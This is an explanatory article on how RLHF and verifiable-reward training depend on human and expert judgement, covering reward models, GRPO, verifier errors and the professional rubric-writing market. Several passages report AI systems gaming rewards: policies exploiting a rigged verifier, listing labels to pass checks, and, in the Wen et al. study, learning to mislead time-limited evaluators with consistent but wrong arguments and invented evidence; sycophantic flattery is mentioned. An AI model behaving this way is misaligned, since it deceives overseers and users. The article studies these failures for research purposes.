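# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from verifiable rewards, and their dependence on expert judgement

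## How human judgements and automatic checks are used to train language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text. Reinforcement learning then shapes how it answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are derived from people's judgements about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a stored solution or running software tests. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. RLVR is newer and is used to train the "reasoning" models that write out long chains of working before they answer.

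Both RLHF and RLVR depend on people making correct judgements. In RLHF, people compare answers. The judgement in RLVR is easier to miss because it happens earlier, when someone chooses the problem, writes the solution or decides which tests a program should pass. If that person is wrong, the model trains on the mistake, often many times.

### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) actually comes next. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,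 straight from pretraining, names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and stray web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

The simplest part of that further training is fine-tuning on example answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers, so the model learns to answer. It learns to imitate one particular answer, token by token. The examples do not show whether another answer would have been better, or which answers to avoid.

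Reinforcement learning supplies that information. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training samples some answers from the policy, assigns each a reward, and adjusts the parameters so that the better-rewarded answers become more probable and the others less. It then samples again from the changed policy. Nobody has to write a good answer, but one has to appear among the samples. The reward is the only information about the task that the policy receives, and it is usually a single number for the whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. A mistake in the middle of a solution is therefore reinforced as much as the rest of the answer if the last line earns the reward.

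### Rewards from people's comparisons

RLHF suits tasks where quality is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost. Checking an explanation against a stored answer can't establish whether it is clear and complete, but a reader can compare two explanations and pick the one they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard pattern in 2022. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

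The second model is the reward model. Developers usually make it from the fine-tuned language model itself, by adding a small layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. To connect such numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

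If one answer has a score of 1.2 and another has a score of 0.2, the difference is 1. Since 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer the first answer 73% of the time. A score has no meaning on its own because the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it assigns to the choices people made. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, and the slope of this quantity determines how strongly each comparison changes the scores. If a labeller agrees with the prediction for the two answers above, the comparison pushes their scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, which is one minus the predicted probability. If the labeller picks the other answer, the comparison pushes the scores in the opposite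 direction with a strength of 0.73. Surprising judgements therefore change the reward model most, whether they come from an expert who spotted a flaw or a hurried labeller who missed one.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. Lambert calls this a useful approximation, but it cannot represent principled disagreement. If half the labellers prefer A for good reasons and half prefer B for other good reasons, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if everyone had chosen at random.

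Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. An answer that has become ten times as probable contributes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3. The factor β sets the size of the penalty. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set it at 0.1 when they trained a model to rewrite search queries. With that value, the tenfold increase lowers the reward by about 0.23, and any smaller gain in the first term does not make up for it.

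The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human opinion. The model learned from a limited set of answers and may give unjustifiably high scores to text unlike them. A policy trained against it for long enough tends to drift towards such text. The penalty limits this drift, but it holds back good changes as well as bad ones.

### Rewards from automatic checks

RLVR uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier. The most basic verifier is a matching rule, which compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and marks its final answer in a fixed format. A short program then extracts that answer, without examining the working, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer, 77, and 0 otherwise.

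For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. If the task is to write a function that computes the nth Fibonacci number, the suite might test that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Many developers give the reward only if every test passes, while others give partial credit.

Mathematical proofs can be checked with a proof checker such as Lean, a formal language whose central program accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. This is the strictest kind of verifier in use. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, stresses that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a careless translation into Lean introduces contradictory assumptions, the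 statement has a valid but worthless proof. One audit in the review covered five benchmarks of formal proofs and reported 4,833 findings, which ranged from such empty statements to statements that could not be proved.

Developers now use both kinds of reward in the same model. DeepSeek-R1, which popularised RLVR, was trained on both in its final stage. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist model for each field and then merging the specialists into one final model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was merged from nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten each. Every specialist needs tasks and rewards for its own field, so developers need trustworthy checks well beyond school mathematics.

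### How GRPO turns rewards into changes in the policy

A reward of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without that model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The advantage of an answer, which sets the direction and strength of its push, is

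advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so, and the pushes in the group sum to zero. The rarer success is, the harder GRPO pushes towards it:

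| Answers accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

When every answer in a group fails, all the rewards equal the mean, so there is no better answer for the policy to move towards. The same holds when every answer succeeds. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if the policy has a 10% chance of success on a prompt, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. In their query-rewriting task, with a plain pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups contained both successes and failures, so the computation used on the other groups yielded no information from the reward.

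DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards the uniform groups. This saves effort but still provides no signal on prompts where every answer fails. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same reward. Lambert points out that this change reduces the weight of groups with a single right answer, which may be the most valuable ones in the batch to learn from.

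### Rubrics, model judges and the errors of a reward

Many tasks have neither a reference answer nor a test. For these, developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid. A rubric for a question about chest pain might add five points for advising emergency care and subtract three for stating a diagnosis as certain. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's answer, then applies the rubric, for instance by deciding whether the answer advises emergency care.

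Any of these rewards can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong or bad answer that the verifier accepts. For example, a function that returns 55 for every input above 1 would pass all three Fibonacci tests described earlier. A false negative is a right or good answer that the verifier rejects, as when a matching rule rejects "0.5" because the stored answer is written "1/2". Reward hacking occurs when training makes the policy better at earning reward in ways that defeat the purpose. In one experiment, models that were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples learned to list each example's label instead, because the verifier checked only the labels.

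*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faults in verifiers, defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers also depends on how often the policy is right. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and all right ones, and the policy is right half the time, fewer than 5% of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the task is so hard that the policy is right only once in a hundred attempts, about 83% of them do. GRPO makes the problem worse. When all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. This is one reason why errors in feedback do more harm as tasks get harder.

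How much harm reward errors do depends on whether they have a pattern. If they are random, the wrong answers that earn a reward have nothing in common, so their effects on training largely cancel out over many samples, while the effects of rewarding right answers accumulate. According to Gupta and Joshi's formula, random errors multiply the average learning signal by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ is the false negative rate, so rates of 10% and 20% leave 70% of the signal. In one study they review, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 72% on a set of competition problems after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with clean rewards.

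An error that the policy can trigger at will can do more damage than random errors. In a second experiment from the review, on arithmetic tasks, researchers rigged the verifier to accept any answer that contained the word "python", and the policy's true success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the rigged rule applied only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The tolerance for random errors also has limits. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other models.

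### What "verifiable" means

"Verifiable" means that a program can decide whether an answer earns the reward, though the program may decide wrongly. The name's history supports this reading. Lambert, a member of the Tülu 3 team that coined the term in 2024, recalls that the method was originally going to be called "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". That name suited mathematics, where one true answer is often available, but it suited code poorly, because many different programs solve the same task and one can only run a checking function on them.

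A pass can also be much stronger or weaker evidence than a fail. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a check for particular faults is evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas passing it means only that the check found none of those faults. With matching rules, by contrast, a pass is usually trustworthy but a fail often is not. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers such rules accept in mathematics are right, but the rules accept only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions.

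Because matching rules so rarely accept a wrong answer, many researchers have regarded RLVR as nearly immune to reward hacking. Lambert similarly says that models are robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code. This view is mostly sound for final answers in mathematics but weaker for code, where a test suite covers only the inputs its writer thought of. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of tests that let wrong programs through, observes that such an error does not average out, because the suite permanently rewards one specific wrong program on one specific task. Whether models learn to exploit these errors in practice is a separate, empirical question.

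Gupta and Joshi identify four ways verification can go wrong. The reference answer or label may be wrong or incomplete. The program that extracts and normalises the answer may have the wrong settings. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct rewordings. The checker, test suite or judge may itself be faulty. Finally, the policy may have enough access to its environment to alter the verifier.

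The training run will not reveal such errors by itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for false positives. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every answer it accepts is right and one in which some are wrong. The rewards are identical in both worlds, so the samples, the updates and the whole training record are too, and no monitor that uses only the record can distinguish them. The reward can even rise while accuracy falls. For example, if the verifier at first accepts 50% of answers, with a tenth of those wrong, and later accepts 60%, with three tenths of those wrong, the reward rises by ten points while the share of right answers falls from 45% to 42%. Only information from outside the loop can reveal the decline, so Moya and colleagues propose audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of the accepted answers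 is correct.

### Where expert judgement enters

Calling a reward automatic says little about how much expertise went into it. Knowledge of a field can enter the process at six points.

- Choosing tasks. Somebody has to find problems that matter, that a check can settle, and that the policy solves sometimes but not always, since the others produce uniform groups.
- Writing reference answers or tests. A reward from a stored answer needs a correct answer as well as a reliable comparison, as Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out. When they went through 600 questions from a widely used collection that pairs plain-language questions with database queries, they had to correct 372.
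- Comparing answers. The labeller's choice is only as good as the labeller's ability to notice what is wrong with the more attractive answer.
- Writing criteria. A model judge can apply a rubric faultlessly and still reward poor answers if the rubric leaves out the thing that matters. Gupta and Joshi therefore separate errors of the judge from errors of the rubric, because a better judge cures only the former.
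- Grading reasoning. A solution can reach the right answer through an invalid step, and catching this means reading the steps. Some reward models learn from labels on individual steps, and those labels are hard to get right: the review cites an estimate that about 20% are wrong in PRM800K, a large public collection of them.
- Auditing the verifier. Somebody has to take answers that the verifier accepted or rejected and work out independently whether it was right.

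The query-rewriting experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, shows that a small amount of expert judgement can improve training. Experts graded roughly 100 rewritten queries and explained what made one better than another. The researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric with four criteria and had a model judge apply it. Before using the judge in training, they compared its scores with expert grades they had held back. They then measured how often a document containing the answer appeared among the top three search results. The rate was 71.9% for the users' original questions and 68.0% after training with the pass-or-fail reward. A finer-grained automatic reward gave the policy a usable signal in 41% of groups, up from 6.5%, but only matched the original questions, at 71.9%. Adding the experts' criteria raised the rate to 74.0%, about two points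 above the original questions. The test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones.

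## InstructGPT: contractors ranking answers, and the professionals hired since

Today's form of RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define with a formula. The researchers showed contractors two clips of a robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors were given a sentence or two of explanation and usually chose within three to five seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the policy trained against its scores. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real scoring formula. The researchers then taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons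 that they made themselves in less than an hour.

None of this took expertise, but the judges had to understand the clips they were comparing. In the game Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. In an earlier project of this kind, labellers and researchers had different ideas of quality, so the model wrote summaries that the labellers liked and the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their labellers closely. They explained their own choices on practice examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and discussed disagreements on video calls. They paid labellers by the hour rather than by the comparison. They also had labellers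 write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

The project produced 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73%, where guessing would give 50%. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%.

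The reward model also learned a bias towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger of the two main reward models scored it higher only 63% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their score by about five points.

### Forty contractors and the work they did

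In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. Most of their prompts came from people trying earlier models on OpenAI's website. They called the trained models InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough pass mark of 75% on each. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The test did not cover knowledge of medicine, law or any other profession. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and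 none had a doctorate. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

The instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. For borderline cases, they suggested asking which answer one would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. While producing the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that did not fully reflect its developers' priorities.

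Contractors wrote example answers for the initial fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,207 training prompts. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the total number of comparisons, but four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before subtracting ties. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor rank the answers to a prompt.

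Where contractors did judge the same answers, they agreed 72.6% of the time. Some disagreements reflect taste and some reflect mistakes, and a single label per comparison gives no way to separate them. The reward model did about as well as could be expected with such labels, predicting 69.6% of the preferences of contractors whose choices it had not learned from.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred it 73% of the time to a large model fine-tuned only on the contractors' example answers, so training on rankings improved on imitation alone. A separate group of contractors, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training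 data, had similar preferences. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3, which helps to explain why other developers adopted the method.

### Why a careful reader was enough

Almost half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. Another 11% asked for ideas, and others asked for a passage to be rewritten or summarised. A careful reader can tell whether a story follows the instructions and whether a summary matches the passage. Contractors could generally skip a comparison if they lacked the expertise for it, so the material that was hardest to judge tended to drop out of the data. The 73% agreement rate covers only the comparisons that remained.

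The same kind of people supplied the training data and judged the result, so an error that contractors could not see would have gone unnoticed both times. Two of the study's other measurements suggest where such errors might lie. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, contractors could check the answer against that text, and InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. People still preferred this small model's answers to those of the full GPT-3, so their preference was not evidence that the model had become more truthful.

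InstructGPT also learned some unintended habits, such as hedging on simple questions. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to know, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. Contractors may have preferred hedged answers, and the reward model may have generalised this preference to questions with a plain answer. If so, the contractors were following their instructions correctly, and hiring better ones would not have fixed the problem.

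### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model that predicts about 70% of people's choices is a useful guide as long as the policy changes only a little. Stiennon and colleagues tested larger changes by training a series of policies against one reward model, each further than the last, and asking labellers to compare the summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

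Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold reward. The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

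They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still held for n up to 60,000.

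Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy predicted the gold preferences little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. For any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

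Random error alone does not easily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy's score equals the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. If the noise varies as much as the true score, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true reward on average, but the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the noise must differ from this simple case, or the proxy must make systematic errors that the policy can exploit, such as scoring long summaries too highly.

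Gao and colleagues used a perfectly consistent reward model as the ground truth, so their exact constants may not apply to people. The general shape does, because Stiennon and colleagues had already found it with human labellers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve, with GPT-4 as the judge, for methods that train the policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It remains unclear how much further one can safely optimise after buying more judgements. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

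One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, using simulated judgements, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. Fresh comparisons can correct such behaviour only if the judges can still tell the policy's good outputs from its bad ones as it changes.

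### Professionals who write the criteria

By 2026 the work had changed. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of the people who do it for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. He explains that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Software was an exception because a program can be run and tested. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies began paying professionals to write one in the form of a rubric.

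On one project that Dzieza describes, several hundred people each wrote a prompt that a user might send, then the ideal answer, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On other projects, some people grade rubrics and others use them to grade chatbots' answers. Some clients want only "stumpers", the workers' term for prompts that the current model gets wrong. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out the work of an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations. A second team then uses these files to set problems for a model.

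InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, but a rubric writer has to decide in advance what any answer must contain, which takes more knowledge. A careful reader might notice that one contract summary is clearer than another, but is unlikely to notice that both leave out the clause that matters. Some of the newer work still resembles the contractors' work. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies hire reporters to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured.

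Most of the figures on this market come from the companies that profit from it. Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment platform for engineers, is among the largest. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He also argued that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, which may be right but is also Mercor's sales pitch. The company claims more than five million experts in its network, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that far fewer, 30,000 contractors, are at work at any one time. Mercor says it pays them more than $4 million a day in total. The average of about $133 each suggests that many of them work only a few hours a day.

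In November 2025, Mercor offered between $20 and $185 an hour for contract work and paid out $1.5 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Its competitor Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. Surge's advertising also mentions Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records, while Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures show whom a company can reach and the most it will pay, but not who wrote a particular rubric.

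Workers' accounts are less favourable. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor cancelled thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell as a project went on. One writer, whom he calls Katya, lost her first project within days of joining it. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and she now had to write prompts that the model failed on in the same amount of time.

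### What the conditions may do to the judgements

Managers on these projects refer to the AI developer only as "the client", and workers who find out its name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Katya never learned what her work was for. This could affect quality, because what makes an answer good depends on its purpose. A lawyer would write different criteria for a memo to a judge than for a letter to a worried tenant. OpenAI's early labellers could ask the researchers how their answers would be used. Detailed instructions may partly replace that contact, but probably not in cases their writer did not foresee.

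Sudden cancellations may also do harm because a worker who moves to an unfamiliar project every few days has less chance to improve with practice. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, kept their good labellers for the whole project and showed them where they disagreed with others, so that they could improve. Clients can also leave altogether. Meta stopped using Mercor after a data breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

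The evidence on time pressure is more direct. One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her prompt so that they would fail. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded machine-written. The data companies forbid this because they sell human expertise, and they say they need the monitoring to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. But a television writer told Dzieza that he read instructions with the timer off and finished long tasks unpaid because he feared losing his place. If many people do this, the recorded times understate how long careful work takes, and managers who rely on them will set limits that are too short.

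Chatbot help is also worrying because it could make professionals' mistakes more alike. Two professionals working separately will often make different mistakes, but if they consult the same chatbot they may well make the same one, and shared mistakes do not average out in training.

These interviews show that such things happen, but not how often, or whether the rubrics are worse as a result, because Dzieza did not measure their quality. Some evidence suggests that training can tolerate careless work. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve their reward model. But that model learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, so other people's choices could outweigh one person's mistakes. A rubric usually applies to a single prompt. If its writer forgets an important criterion and no reviewer notices, every answer the policy gives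 to that prompt is rewarded without regard to that criterion.

An experiment could settle the question. Independent professionals could grade rubrics written under eight-hour and three-and-a-half-hour limits, without knowing which were which. The data companies are well placed to run this test because they already set the limits, record the hours and pay people to review the work.

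## Experiments with evaluators who could not check the answers

InstructGPT's contractors could usually skip comparisons that they lacked the expertise to judge. Developers cannot leave out such tasks indefinitely, because they want models to improve at hard tasks too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people judge answers without enough time to check them properly. They used standard RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one for reading and one for programming, and compared people's verdicts with the known correct answers before and after training.

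### Approval rose but accuracy did not

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. The programming task used algorithmic problems from APPS to solve in Python. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The researchers could measure true accuracy because several people without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

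The evaluators were reasonably well qualified. Most of the 35 on the reading task were teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten on the programming task were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. All had passed a trial round, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

None of the three rewards used in training measured correctness directly. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the third reward on how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests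 per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the full suite. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

In all three settings accuracy barely changed, while approval rose and the evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
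|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of wrong answers cannot explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

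Before training, wrong answers were often easy to spot. An argument might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence, and a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, wrong arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked more relevant, although the model had invented some of it. Wrong programs were harder to read and more often handled the simple inputs that evaluators chose, but still failed on others. Nobody had asked the models to mislead evaluators, but training rewarded answers that looked right to a hurried reader or passed two easy tests.

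As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the faulty rewards were the cause, since both experiments used reinforcement learning.

### Faults in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the set-up. The training code cut each reading passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that the cuts had made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models did not see the passage at all. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward models could not recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy came to choose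 the same option, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed most of the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original fall in accuracy. The newer model, the added reasoning or both may have prevented the fall, but they did not test these changes separately.

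Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long sources either. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model but a poor one to withhold it from the policy. The original paper mentioned neither restriction.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers still stands, but the rerun greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The reading experiments are better understood as showing what a policy may learn when it cannot find the right answer but can still earn reward by sounding right. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence, although the code also shortened about a third of those problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length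 may have encouraged dense, unreadable solutions. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, which has also appeared outside the laboratory, for instance in the flattery GPT-4o learned in 2025.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern with a model judge in place of people. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was this low because Zhou had stopped the model from writing out its reasoning. In another run, on a related set of problems, the model could reason before answering. It started at 84% accuracy, which left few wrong answers to make more convincing, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points.

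### Why the same error rate does more harm on harder tasks

Simple arithmetic shows how much the supply of wrong answers matters. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = 0.1 × (1 − p) / (0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p)

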